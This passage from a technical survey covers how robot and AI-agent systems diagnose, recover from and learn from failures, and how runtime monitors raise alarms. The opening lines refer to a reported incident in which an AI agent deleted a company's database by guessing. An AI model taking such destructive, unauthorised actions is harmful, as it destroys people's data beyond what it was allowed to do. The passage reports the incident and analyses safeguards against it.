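However, the recovery would depend mostly on the undo window. Crane noticed that his data was missing without a diagnosis, and he would not have needed one to reverse the deletion. A diagnosis is more useful when the damage is less obvious, because it can identify which of many actions to undo.

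Undo comes after the wrong action, so it mainly prevents failure in the sense of saving the task. It can also prevent a failure outright if "failure" means the permanent loss of the data. It would not have prevented the deletion itself or the interruption before someone restored the database, and it would not stop an agent from making the same guess again. Preventing a repeat would take a further change, such as a token that cannot delete data.

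### Failures that happen only in simulation

A failure in a simulator or a world model's prediction does no harm. If a system simulates a proposed action, diagnoses the simulated failure and chooses a different action, the real failure never occurs. The original inequality can hold because the diagnosis comes before the real action. The system has to finish simulating, judging and choosing before the real t_stop, and the simulation has to be accurate enough to reveal the failure.

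This is prevention in the strictest sense, since it averts the failure. It doesn't contradict Pappa and colleagues' claim, which is about real failures. Simulated failures can also help a robot avoid the same mistake in later attempts. For example, PREFAIL learned from replays of failed simulated runs to warn of later falls in time.

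## Recovering within the same attempt

REFLECT's planner writes an entirely new plan to complete the task after a failure. Later systems first check how much of the old plan is still usable.

### Retry, adjust or replan

*Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a VLM planner with a VLA that moves the robot. The VLM splits the task into sub-tasks and gives each one an instruction and a step limit. After every few action chunks, a verifier labels the current sub-task as completed, ongoing or failed. The verifier uses simple rules or small models where they are good enough and queries the VLM for harder judgements.

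If a sub-task fails or runs out of steps, or the plan ends before the robot has reached the goal, the VLM diagnoses the problem and chooses a response:

- *Retry* repeats the sub-task unchanged.
- *Adjust* changes the sub-task's instruction, target or settings and keeps the rest of the plan.
- *Replan* rewrites all the sub-tasks that the robot has not finished.

In one example, a robot carries a can of Coke to a scanner, but the scan fails because the barcode is out of view. The VLM attributes the failure to the can's orientation rather than the grasp, so it keeps the completed steps and rewrites the rest of the plan. The robot then turns the can and lines it up before scanning again, whereas a plain retry would have scanned the wrong side.

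Goal2Skill lets the robot attempt each sub-task up to three times, with at most 320 steps per attempt and 1,300 steps for the whole episode. A single difficult sub-task can therefore use 960 steps, almost three quarters of the episode's limit. If the robot finishes the plan without reaching the goal, the VLM can diagnose the failure and replan at most three more times. It records each diagnosis, the correction it tried and the result, which helps it avoid repeating a correction that didn't work.

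The final goal check can also catch the verifier's mistakes. In one simulated run, the robot had to press a button and then lift two containers. The verifier marked the second container as lifted when it was still in place. The VLM found the false entry only after the plan had ended, and then made the robot repeat the lift.

Liu, Hu and colleagues measured how much the diagnosis contributes by removing it in two simulated tasks. The system could still detect failures, but could respond only by repeating the same sub-task. Success fell from 46% to 30% on one task and from 10% to 5% on the other. This is better evidence for diagnosis than a comparison with the policy alone would be, because both versions could try again. But it covers only two tasks, and the robot failed most episodes of each even with the diagnosis.

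### Returning to an earlier step

A robot can also return to an earlier step before trying again. *Can VLMs Diagnose and Recover from VLA Manipulation Faults?* (2026) introduces VLA-FixBench, a set of robot faults labeled by type, task stage and repair. It also describes a system in which a VLM identifies where and when the robot went off course. The system stops the robot, rolls execution back to an earlier safe step and applies a correction from there.

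A real robot can move its arm back to an earlier position, but a cup it knocked over stays on its side. Rollback therefore works better when the arm has drifted from its target than when the robot has disturbed the scene.

The researchers also had human experts provide the feedback, to estimate how much a near-perfect diagnoser could help. Expert feedback raised success by 13% on LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and by 35% on real robots. It is unclear from the abstract whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Either way, the policy's success rate on LIBERO without help must have been below about 89%, since success cannot exceed 100%. The strongest policies now complete about 97% of standard LIBERO tasks, so expert feedback could improve their success rate there much less.

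The experts' gains are an upper bound. The researchers tested 20 VLMs and concluded that current models are still limited in how reliably they can help robots recover. Model-generated corrections can still help: in *FailSafe*, Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLM to supply recovery movements and report that it improved three VLAs by up to 22.6% on average in simulation.

### How often policies recover alone

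A diagnosing module is useful only if the policy does better with it than without it. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often six policies, without a diagnosing module, could complete a task from a state in which an earlier attempt had gone wrong.

The researchers ran several policies on 130 LIBERO tasks and collected the failures that occurred naturally. They used a VLM to find when the failure began in each video, then retrieved the simulator's state from that part of the run. The VLM also rated how difficult recovery would be, and people reviewed its ratings. A state qualified only if the current plan would fail from there but some other series of actions would complete the task.

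This produced 2,178 failure states at four levels of difficulty. The table shows the highest success rate among the six policies at each level, for each of LIBERO's four task groups.

| Level | What recovery requires | Spatial | Object | Goal | LIBERO-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repeating the failed action | 40.8% | 56.4% | 56.9% | 39.4% |
| 2 | Changing the action to suit the object's new position | 13.2% | 41.9% | 41.8% | 20.6% |
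| 3 | Restoring the object before resuming the task | 14.2% | 35.2% | 8.9% | 17.6% |
| 4 | Restoring or removing something else that blocks the task | 12.4% | 12.2% | 3.9% | 0.0% |

A missed grasp that leaves the object in place is a level 1 failure. At level 2, a moka pot might have fallen on its side, so the robot may need to grasp it from a different direction. At level 4, a bowl might block the way to a wine bottle, so the robot has to move the bowl first even though the task doesn't mention it.

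Success rates fall from at most 56.9% at level 1 to at most 12.4% at level 4, though levels 2 and 3 are about equally hard in the Spatial tasks. The level 4 results are based on fewer failure states because such failures are rarer.

The tests only approximate each failure. The researchers moved loose objects by up to 2 cm and started half of the trials with the gripper open and half with it fully closed. These changes test whether a policy can handle similar situations, but an object that was in the gripper when the failure happened may no longer be there when the test begins.

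A robot can recover from a level 1 failure by trying again, without an explanation of what went wrong. At levels 3 and 4, it has to recognise what needs fixing before it resumes the task. A diagnosis should therefore help most at the levels where policies alone do worst, if the robot can carry out the correction.

### Why repeated attempts make things worse

Policies often continue as if a failed action had worked. In one run, a robot missed a bowl and then moved its empty gripper to the plate where the bowl belonged. *FLARE* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this kind of weakness to training on demonstrations without failures, which give a policy no examples of how to recover.

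When a policy does try again, it tends to repeat the same movement. In the wine bottle example, one policy reached as if the path were clear and hit the bowl again, which made the scene harder to recover. Each failed attempt can push objects into positions less like those in the policy's training data, so the next attempt is less likely to work.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found that the six policies' average success rate fell after the failure, from 38.3% to 5.0% on the Object tasks and from 26.2% to 0.3% on LIBERO-100. They also saved the simulator's state every 20 steps during one failed attempt at stacking bowls, then restarted the policy from each saved state. The policy completed the task from the two states before the failure but from none of the later ones.

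This makes an early diagnosis more useful than a late one, even if both are correct. A wrapper like PhyAgentOS, which waits until the policy has finished, has to start from whatever scene the failed retries left.

Shorter action chunks also help. In all four groups of tasks, recovery became less likely as chunks grew from 4 to 32 actions. These policies take 20 actions per second, so a chunk of 4 lasts 0.2 seconds and a chunk of 32 lasts 1.6. With the longest chunks, the policy can spend more than a second acting on an outdated view of the scene.

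### Training on recoveries

Training a policy on examples of recovery might help it recover better. Four people controlled the simulated robot by hand and recorded 3,184 successful recoveries from 413 failure states, none of which appear in the test. Liu, Zhang and colleagues then trained two VLAs on a mix of these recordings and ordinary LIBERO demonstrations.

| Policy | Recovery before | Recovery after | Ordinary tasks before | Ordinary tasks after |
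|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR00T N1.5 | 17.8% | 21.2% | 86.5% | 87.2% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 23.0% | 25.4% | 97.1% | 96.6% |

The gains were only a few points, even though recoveries made up about 40% of the video frames in the training mixture. (The paper's text gives OpenVLA-OFT's starting figure as 20.8%, but the model's scores on the four groups of tasks average 23.0%.) The training also made almost no difference on ordinary tasks, where a policy that had learned to recover from its own mistakes should have succeeded more often. OpenVLA-OFT had little room to improve there, but GR00T N1.5 still failed more than one episode in eight.

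The researchers also gave the policies images from earlier in the episode, so the policies could compare the scene before and after the failure. They report that this raised recovery to 18.9% for GR00T N1.5 and 26.8% for OpenVLA-OFT. According to the paper's appendix, however, these versions were also trained on the recovery data. Compared with versions trained on the same data without the extra images, OpenVLA-OFT gained 1.4 points and GR00T N1.5 lost 2.3, so the benefit of the images is unclear.

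### GPT-6 Astra's recoveries

General-purpose models that control a robot directly can recover from many of their own errors. Du and colleagues used their critic's labels to find 12,163 failed actions by GPT-6 Astra on 12 benchmarks, then checked whether a later action corrected each one. The critic labelled recordings afterwards, so GPT-6 Astra recovered without feedback from the critic.

A failure counts as recovered if a later action clearly repairs it or works around it. For example, a missed grasp counts as recovered if the object rises with the gripper after a second grasp. In one episode, GPT-6 Astra could not grasp a ball inside a cup, so it picked up the cup with the ball in it, which also counts.

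By this measure, GPT-6 Astra recovered from 38.9% of its failed actions within ten further actions and from 57.7% by the end of the episode. The rate was 63.7% for failed grasps and 35.7% for alignment failures, such as a plug that misses its socket. It was lowest, at 29.6%, when a tool made contact but did not have the intended effect. Persistence helped little with these last two kinds of failure, for which the recovery rate rose by less than three percentage points after the first 30 actions. A correct diagnosis might not help much either, because a robot that knows a plug is misaligned can still lack the precision to insert it.

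These rates can't be compared directly with those from LIBERO-Recover, where a policy has to complete the whole task. Du and colleagues count a recovery even if the episode later fails for another reason.

Among successful episodes, 49.8% contained at least one failed action. The next table shows how success varied with the number of failed actions, first with all episodes pooled and then with each benchmark weighted equally.

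| Failed actions in the episode | Success, episodes pooled | Success, benchmarks weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.1% | 85.7% |
| One or two | 40.3% | 72.0% |
| Three or more | 13.3% | 48.5% |

The 35-percentage-point gap in success between episodes with one or two failed actions and those with none partly reflects task difficulty. Hard tasks cause more failed actions and are also more likely to end in failure for other reasons. RoboDojo, a hard benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 22% of episodes, supplies 2,100 of the roughly 2,700 episodes. When each benchmark has equal weight, the gap shrinks to about 14 points. On another benchmark, Astranomy, episodes with one or two failed actions succeeded slightly more often than those with none (75% against 71%).

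Even the smaller gap is not a causal estimate, because tasks within a benchmark also differ in difficulty. Failed actions can also result from an episode going badly, since such an episode may last longer and give the robot more time to make mistakes. To measure the harm done by a failed action, researchers would have to restart the episode from the same state, with and without the failure, and compare the results.

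GPT-6 Astra's recoveries are also slow. On 74 tasks that both models attempted, it typically took 31.9 seconds to choose its next action, compared with 0.11 seconds for π0.5.

GPT-6 Astra also sometimes fails to detect that it has dropped an object. In 9.5% of its grasp failures, it issued a command to lift or carry the object when the gripper was already empty. Du and colleagues suggest running the critic during the episode to report such losses as they happen.

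### Recovery by written programs

Even a correct diagnosis is of little use if the policy cannot carry out the correction. In *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers* (2026), a robot had to close a drawer before its next task. π0.5, instructed with two different wordings, succeeded in 1 of 280 attempts. A short program written to slide the drawer shut succeeded in 138 of 140.

*Recova* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) uses a language model to write such programs before the robot needs them. The model builds a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of the robot's workstation, from camera recordings and the robot's past movements, then attempts the task there. When an attempt fails, the model diagnoses the failure, gives the recovery a short name such as "push the stuck ring down", and writes and tests a program to perform it.

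The slow work of writing and testing therefore happens outside the episode, so the system only has to recognise the failure and select a recovery while the episode is running.

Some recoveries restore the scene, for example by standing a fallen object upright. Others change the approach, for example by opening an oven from another direction. Recova also records successful recoveries in the twin, and the researchers use these recordings to train a separate recovery policy.

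In simulation, the written programs perform the recoveries, taking over when the task policy stalls or runs out of time. Recova completed 78.8% of tasks on LIBERO-Pro, a version of LIBERO with rearranged objects and altered instructions, compared with 71.7% for the best alternative. On MolmoSpaces, which includes opening and closing cabinets and drawers, it completed 64.9%, compared with 38.0%. The comparisons are between whole systems, so they do not show how much of the advantage comes from recovery. The totals also include episodes in which the program completed the task itself instead of returning control to the policy.

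On real robots, the learned recovery policy does this work, with a VLM (Gemini 3.8 Flash) watching the cameras:

1. The VLM compares recent images with the initial scene and decides whether to intervene.
2. If the robot has disturbed the scene, the VLM names the recovery it needs, and the recovery policy attempts it within a fixed time.
3. The VLM checks whether the scene is ready for another attempt. Objects do not have to be exactly where they started.
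4. If the scene is ready, the arm returns to its home position and the task policy starts again.

The third step guards against the problem seen in LIBERO-Recover, where policies tried again in scenes that they had already spoiled.

The real-robot test also measures the effect of recovery more clearly, because it compares the same task policy with and without recovery. Over 80 trials of four tasks, successes rose from 62 (77.5%) to 70 (87.5%). The largest gains, 15 percentage points each, were in stacking rings and packing a pencil box, where one misplaced object can block every later step. With 20 trials per task, however, 15 points is only three trials.

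Recova hands over to a person when it has no suitable recovery or its recovery attempt fails. It also hands over if the policy has stalled without disturbing the scene, because there is nothing to restore. After two interventions in a row on the same task, a person demonstrates the whole task, which keeps the robot from repeating the same failure indefinitely.

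## Using one failure to prevent later ones

A diagnosis comes too late to prevent the failure it describes, but it can help prevent later ones. Post-hoc analysis is most useful when there is time before the next attempt. If a robot will not repeat a task until tomorrow, a model can take a minute to analyze the recording and an engineer can work on it all afternoon.

To prevent later failures, a diagnosis has to change something that the next attempt will use. It can become a written lesson in the system's memory, part of a model that predicts failures, training data for the policy, or a reason for engineers to redesign the system.

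### Written lessons

An early system of this kind was *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), which is unrelated to REFLECT despite the similar name. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the trajectory and writes a short note on what to do differently. The agent then starts the task again with the note in its prompt. It keeps at most the last three notes because language models at the time could not read very long prompts.

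In one text-based household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. Both were on desk 1, but the agent took the mug and went to look for a lamp on desk 2, where there was none. In a note on the failure, the agent wrote that it had searched in the wrong order and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt, it went straight to desk 1, picked up the mug and turned on the lamp. Only the lamp's location seems to have helped, since the agent still picked up the mug first.

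With such notes, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks within 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that also retried, but without notes, stopped improving after six or seven rounds and finished about 22 percentage points lower, which is good evidence that the notes helped. However, each new attempt took place in the same room with the objects back in their original places, and a note about desk 1 would not help in another room.

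Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied-Harness*, apply the idea to robots controlled by GPT-6 Astra. One copy of the model, the Actor, moves the robot with five simple commands. After each attempt, another copy, the Reflector, goes through these steps:

1. It compares what the robot was supposed to do with what the images, robot positions and feedback show.
2. It assigns the problem to one of five categories, such as contact and pose control or spatial grounding.
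3. It writes guidance that names the operation to change and the conditions under which the change applies.
4. It merges the guidance with the Actor's existing instructions and resolves any contradictions.

The Reflector also keeps a history of outcomes, diagnoses and guidance for each task, and a second memory for principles that may apply to several tasks. Neither copy of the model receives further training. The table shows the success rates before the first round of reflection and after the fourth.

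| Benchmark | Before | After four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin 2.0 (50 tasks in varied scenes) | 59.2% | 82.4% |
| RoboSPA, spatial reasoning | 78.2% | 94.0% |
| RoboSPA, long tasks | 43.0% | 59.5% |
| RMBench (tasks that require memory) | 71.7% | 94.4% |

On RoboTwin 2.0, the failure rate fell from 40.8% to 17.6%, with most of the improvement in the early rounds. Without the long-term memory, the success rate on the long RoboSPA tasks was 48.5% instead of 59.5%.

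### A causal model of past failures

Lessons can also take the form of probabilities. In earlier work, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro had built a model that explained why a cube had fallen off a stack. In *A Causal-based Approach to Explain, Predict and Prevent Failures in Robotic Tasks* (Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro, 2022), they use the same kind of model before the robot lets go of the cube:

1. A simulator drops a cube onto another 40,000 times, choosing the sideways offsets *x* and *y* and the drop height *h* at random.
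2. From the results, an algorithm learns a *Bayesian network*, a graph of which variables affect which others, with a table of probabilities. The table gives P(cube stays on top | x, y, h) for 75 combinations of position and height.
3. Before a new drop, the system looks up the chance of success for the planned position.
4. If the chance is too low, the system searches outward from the planned position for the nearest combination with a high enough chance, and moves the cube there.

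The simulator chose the positions at random, so a hidden third factor is unlikely to explain the link between position and outcome. The correction also explains the failure. If the system has to move the cube left, the planned position was too far right.

In 40,000 new simulated drops, the corrections reduced the failure rate from 74% to 1.9%. But the model also predicted failure for 42% of the drops that would have succeeded. These false alarms matter little when a correction is a small movement of the arm, but they would matter more if each warning stopped a production line.

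Errors can also build up over several actions. Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro tested this with a robot that stacks three cubes on a base. Without corrections, 81% of the simulated towers failed. Corrections based on a model of individual drops reduced the failure rate to 18%, and corrections based on a model of the whole tower reduced it to 20%. The whole-tower model needed 800,000 simulated trials, compared with 40,000 for the single-drop model.

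The larger model, which covers the whole tower, can catch errors that the smaller one misses. In one example, each cube was a centimetre off in the same direction. Every drop looked safe on its own, but on a real robot the tower fell at the third cube in all three trials. The larger model's correction moved the first cube slightly, and all three corrected towers stood. However, the larger model was even more cautious than the smaller one, and predicted failure for about nine in ten of the towers that would have stood without correction.

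### Retraining on failures

A third option is to change the policy. *VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) finds failures in simulation, repairs them and trains the policy on the repaired versions. It first generates random scenes and selects those that look least like the policy's training data, removing near duplicates. When the policy fails in one of these scenes, a VLM describes what went wrong and writes a repair plan from a library of 16 skills, such as re-estimating an object's position or approaching it from another direction.

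Ordinary motion-planning software turns the plan into movements. If the repaired attempt completes the task in the simulator, VLAMotor adds the attempt to the training data. Otherwise the VLM diagnoses the new failure and tries again, up to a set limit.

Liao and colleagues tested three policies on four kinds of task. The policies passed 92 of 1,200 simulated tests before the extra training and 683 of 1,200 after it. The two sets of tests were different, though, and VLAMotor had selected the first set because the original policies were likely to fail it. The second set may have been easier, in which case the comparison overstates the improvement.

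The test on a real robot is fairer, because both versions of the policy π0.5 attempted the same 80 cases. The original failed all of them and the retrained version completed 46. These were again unusually hard cases, so the result does not show how much the training improves everyday performance. It also does not show how much the diagnosis contributed, because Liao and colleagues did not train a third version on the same number of ordinary demonstrations from similar scenes.

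A policy can also learn from failures that nobody has explained. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method developed by the robotics company Physical Intelligence. Robots attempt a task, people mark each episode as a success or a failure, and an expert sometimes takes control to correct a mistake. A second neural network, the *value function* V, then learns to predict from the robot's observations how the rest of an episode will go. The reward *r* is −1 for each step before the last, 0 for the last step of a success and a large negative number for the last step of a failure. In an episode that is going well, V is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left.

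RECAP uses V to judge each action by its *advantage*, which measures how much better things went over the next N steps than V had predicted:

A = (r_t + … + r_{t+N−1}) + V(o_{t+N}) − V(o_t)

Here o_t is what the robot observes at step t. Suppose V predicts that 100 steps remain. Ten steps later the robot has dropped a part, and V now predicts another 160. The advantage is −10 − 160 + 100 = −70, so the actions in that stretch made things worse. If only 80 steps had remained, the advantage would have been −10 − 80 + 100 = +10. (These numbers are an illustration. RECAP rescales the values for each task.)

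The policy then trains on both good and bad actions, each labeled by whether its advantage was above a threshold ("positive") or not. Expert corrections always receive the positive label. When the robot is deployed, its input always includes the positive label, which steers it towards the kind of action that went well.

On some of the hardest tasks, including folding varied laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled tasks completed per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours without a break. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey from November, describes this kind of learning from deployment as having recently become practical at scale.

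RECAP shows that preventing repeated failures does not always require an explanation. Its value function drops when the robot makes a mistake, which helps locate the failure but does not identify the cause. Explanations can still help people decide what to train for. AHA's feedback, for example, helped improve the reward functions used in training. RECAP's gains look much larger than the few points gained in LIBERO-Recover by fine-tuning on human-controlled recoveries, although the tasks and policies are too different for a direct comparison.

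### Redesign by engineers

Sometimes the policy is adequate and the system around it is at fault. In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a VLA that completed 80% of short, single-skill tasks in a simulated home. They had a language model, Kimi K3, direct the same VLA through 20 longer tasks of 2 to 15 subtasks each, such as fetching items from different parts of a kitchen. Together they completed 19 of 100 episodes. If each subtask had independently succeeded 80% of the time, the average completion rate would have been 41%, so weak individual skills could not account for all the failures.

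To diagnose the 81 failures, the researchers had OpenAI's coding agent Codex analyse each recording three times, and people checked its suggestions against the simulator's records. They attributed each failure to the earliest error that kept the robot from completing the task, ignoring any from which it recovered. On a sample of 30 failures, three reviewers all agreed on the general category in 26 cases.

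Wang and colleagues attributed 17 failures to planning, 21 to navigation and 43 to manipulation. In many of the navigation failures, the robot got to the right part of the room but stopped where its arm could not easily reach the object. They then made four additions to the system without changing the VLA.

| Addition | Purpose | Success afterwards | Failures rescued | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
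| Task summaries from demonstration videos | Choosing the right target and order | 25% | 8 | 2 |
| Searchable memory of earlier images | Keeping track of progress | 29% | 7 | 3 |
| Check and correction of the robot's position | Stopping within reach of the object | 40% | 15 | 4 |
| Correction of the gripper's position | Grasping and placing accurately | 47% | 10 | 3 |

In 29 of the 40 rescues, the episode had previously failed for the reason the addition was meant to address, so the diagnoses were a fairly good guide to what would help. Success also rose from 18% to 49% on 100 new episodes with different layouts, and from 5 to 13 of 20 trials on a real robot.

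The next table follows the original 100 episodes from the first version of the system to the last. Each row shows what happened to the episodes that started in one category.

| Original result | Success | Planning failure | Navigation failure | Manipulation failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (19) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning failure (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation failure (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
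| Manipulation failure (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |

The redesign repaired 30 of the 81 failures but caused failures in two of the 19 episodes that had succeeded. In another 12 episodes, it corrected the planning or navigation failure, but the robot then failed at manipulation. Manipulation failures therefore rose from 43 to 47, even though the redesign had repaired nine of the original 43. A diagnosis usually covers the first thing that stopped the robot, and an engineer cannot tell from it what would have gone wrong next.

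Redesign also has to be weighed against using a better policy. Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the VLA that Shen and colleagues tested, completed 44% of the same episodes and 45% of the new ones without any of these additions.

The most effective of the four additions prevents the failure by checking the robot's position before the arm starts to reach. The engineers learned where to put this check from post-hoc analysis. Railway made a similar change after the PocketOS deletion by lengthening its undo window, though this makes a repeat less harmful rather than less likely.

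### Wrong lessons

A wrong diagnosis made during an episode can spoil that episode, and later ones too if the system stores it as a lesson. The risk is considerable for software agents, since even the better methods identify the exact faulty step in only about half of the Who&When runs.

Models are especially likely to draw wrong lessons when they have no outside evidence about whether they succeeded. Shinn and colleagues tested this with 50 hard programming problems. GPT-4 solved 60% on its first attempt, and 68% when it could run tests it had written and reflect on the results. When it reflected without running tests, it solved 52%, because it could not tell which programs already worked, and it broke some of them while trying to correct them. Running tests without written reflection left the score at 60%. Eight percentage points is only four programs here, but the results suggest that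 reflection helped only when GPT-4 had test results to work from.

Bad tests can mislead the model as well. On one set of Python problems, 16.3% of the programs that passed GPT-4's own tests were wrong, and the agent submitted them without further changes. It scored 77.1%, below the 80.1% that GPT-4 scored without reflection. On another set, where only 1.4% of the programs that passed were wrong, reflection raised the score from 80.1% to 91.0%.

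Basing diagnoses on evidence still helps with much stronger models. When Fan and colleagues no longer required GPT-6 Astra to base its diagnoses on what the recording showed, success on the long RoboSPA tasks fell from 59.5% to 52.3%. Without the Reflector, it was 43.0%. Lessons produced without that requirement were therefore better than none here, unlike in the programming test. But the Reflector normally also receives the outcome of each attempt, so the experiment did not test self-correction without any feedback.

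One safeguard is to test a lesson before keeping it. VLAMotor adds a repair to the training data only after it has worked in the simulator. Fan and colleagues mention SenseNova-RoboRSI, which revises a robot agent's instructions and keeps only the changes that pass a new evaluation. Such a test can show that a change works, which may be enough to prevent repeats, even though it doesn't prove that the diagnosis behind the change was right.

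### Lessons that do not transfer

A correct lesson may apply only to the situation it came from. Shinn and colleagues also tried Reflexion on 100 shopping requests on a simulated retail website. They stopped after four rounds because the agent was not improving and its notes were not useful. They concluded that the method works poorly when a task requires the agent to try very different approaches. An agent can record that its last search failed and still not know which search would succeed.

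The source of written guidance can also matter for robots. Wang and colleagues' system used task summaries drawn from demonstrations rather than failures. With the rest of the system intact, it succeeded in 39% of episodes without summaries, 40% with summaries of videos from real homes, and 47% with summaries of videos from the same simulated environment.

Embodied-Harness has a memory meant to store principles that carry over between tasks, but its rounds of improvement mostly show what the system can learn by practising the same tasks. Fan and colleagues leave transfer between tasks and between robots to future work.

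Some failures also have causes that the available kind of lesson cannot fix. After VLAMotor's retraining, 517 of the 1,200 simulated tests still failed. Liao and colleagues inspected these failures and found that many came from unexplained jitter, which knocked the object out of position, or from erratic movements that made the camera lose sight of it. They attribute most of the remaining failures to the policy's architecture or original training, which more examples of successful grasps would not fix.

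### One failure per lesson

Even perfect lessons would leave many failures in place. As an illustration, suppose that a robot can fail in several independent ways, and that failure mode *i* occurs with probability p_i in each episode. Suppose also that engineers cure each mode completely after it first occurs, before the next episode begins. Each mode can then cause at most one failure, and the expected number of failures in *n* episodes is

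Σ [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Each term is the chance that the mode occurs at least once. Without any cures, the expected number of failures would be n · Σ p_i. The table compares three robots for which this number is the same.

| Failure modes | 100 episodes, no cures | 100 episodes, with cures | 1,000 episodes, no cures | 1,000 episodes, with cures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at 10% | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
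| Ten at 1% each | 10 | 6.3 | 100 | 10.0 |
| A hundred at 0.1% each | 10 | 9.5 | 100 | 63.2 |

Learning from failures works very well when a few causes account for most of them. It hardly helps over 100 episodes when the causes are many and rare, because most failures are happening for the first time. The shrinking gains in Embodied-Harness's later rounds fit this pattern, since a system that learns from its failures tends to meet the common ones first. The gains may also have shrunk because the remaining failures were harder to fix.

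Sharing lessons across a fleet helps because *n* can then include every robot's episodes. If 1,000 robots each attempt a task once, one after another, the lesson from the first robot's failure can help the other 999 avoid it. But if they all work at the same time, many can fail in the same way before anyone has diagnosed the first failure.

The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that every diagnosis is right, every fix is complete and no fix causes a new failure. Wang and colleagues' redesign did not meet the last two assumptions.

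Each lesson, good or bad, requires at least one failure. That is acceptable when the failure is a dropped spoon, but not when it is an injury or the loss of the only copy of a company's data. Learning from simulated failures avoids the need for a real one, but only where the simulator matches reality. In Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro's earlier experiments, simulated and real attempts to stack a cube had the same outcome only about 70% of the time.

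## Alarms raised during execution

A *runtime monitor* scores an episode while the robot is still moving and raises an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Unlike a post-hoc diagnosis, the alarm can come before t_stop, the last moment when stopping would prevent the failure.

Monitors differ mainly in what they score. Some use the policy's internal activity, some check whether its successive action chunks agree, and others measure how unfamiliar the robot's observations are. Most update their score only when the policy is about to choose its next actions. If an object slips halfway through an action chunk, such a monitor cannot react until the chunk ends.

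### Reading the policy's internal features

*SAFE* (Gu and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that when the VLA π0-FAST was failing at simulated household tasks, its internal features tended to fall in the same region whatever the task. In one episode, they entered this "failure zone" after the robot dropped a pot.

SAFE turns this into an alarm as follows:

1. Each time the VLA chooses actions, SAFE takes the activity of its last layer and combines it into one vector, e_t.
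2. A small neural network *g*, followed by a squashing function σ, converts the vector into a number between 0 and 1.
3. SAFE adds that number to a running total, s_t = σ(g(e_1)) + … + σ(g(e_t)).
4. If s_t exceeds a threshold for that point in the episode, SAFE raises an alarm.

SAFE trains a network on episodes labelled only as success or failure, so nobody has to mark when each failure began. Training pushes the network's score up throughout failed episodes and down throughout successful ones. SAFE adds less than a millisecond to each decision.

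Gu and colleagues measured detection quality by AUROC, the chance that a random failed episode scores higher than a random successful one. Guessing gives 0.5. On simulated tasks absent from training, SAFE averaged 0.78. On a real robot, it scored 0.87 on familiar tasks but only 0.64 on new ones.

Such scores can be misleading if failed episodes last longer than successful ones. The LIBERO simulator ends an episode when the robot succeeds and otherwise lets it run to the time limit, so a monitor that only counted steps would look perfect. Gu and colleagues avoided this by comparing all episodes of a task at the length of the shortest one.

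People watched videos of failed episodes and marked when they would have taken over, to judge how early the alarms came. SAFE raised some alarms before those marks. It flagged 40% of π0-FAST's failures on LIBERO right after the first timestep. The robot has barely moved by then, so these alarms probably reflect a scene or instruction that the policy handles badly, not an error in progress. In the real-robot examples, the alarm came after the policy had frozen or the object had slipped out of the gripper.

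### Setting the threshold

A lower threshold gives earlier alarms but more false ones. Many monitors set it by *conformal prediction*, which uses a separate set of successful episodes to limit the rate of false alarms. The simplest version has three steps:

1. Collect *n* successful episodes and record the highest score in each.
2. Choose α, the highest acceptable chance of a false alarm in a successful episode.
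3. Sort the *n* scores and use the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.

With n = 50 and α = 0.05, the formula gives 51 × 0.95 = 48.45, which rounds up to 49, so the threshold is the 49th smallest score. If a new successful episode resembles the old ones, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. The episode causes a false alarm only if that score is one of the top two, which has a 2/51, or 3.9%, chance.

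The method needs at least 19 successful episodes to guarantee a false-alarm rate of at most 5%. With only ten, the threshold would be the 11th smallest of ten scores, which does not exist. The guarantee also holds only on average over possible calibration sets, so even with 50 episodes there is about a 28% chance that the threshold from one particular set has a true false-alarm rate above 5%.

Scores often change over time even in successful episodes, so SAFE and several other monitors use a time-varying threshold. They compute the average score of successful episodes at each point in the episode, then add a margin wide enough that a new successful episode should stay below the threshold throughout with probability 1 − α.

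Alarms can come much earlier with a changing threshold than with a constant one. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, tested both on STAC, a monitor that samples many possible action chunks and checks whether they agree with the previous ones. In a simulated task of placing a square nut on a peg, STAC raised its alarm after an average of 352 steps with a constant threshold and 119 with a changing one. A successful episode took 151 steps.

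Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on false alarms only if new episodes resemble the calibration episodes, and it does not guarantee how many failures a monitor catches. When Gu and colleagues calibrated SAFE on familiar tasks and tested it on new ones, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks. One of these was π0-FAST on LIBERO, where SAFE gave its earliest alarms. Those alarms may have come early partly because the threshold was too low for the new tasks.

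### Detecting novelty without failure data

SAFE needs examples of failure, which can be expensive or dangerous to collect. FAIL-Detect, the method that Xu and colleagues introduce, learns from successes alone and treats unfamiliar observations as a sign of trouble:

1. A neural network *f* learns to turn observations from successful demonstrations into random noise with a standard bell-curve distribution. Each observation *O* combines image features with the robot's own position data.
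2. During a new episode, FAIL-Detect applies the same transformation, Z = O + f(O).
3. The score is the squared length of *Z*. A familiar observation produces noise of ordinary size, while an unfamiliar one tends to produce a larger *Z*.
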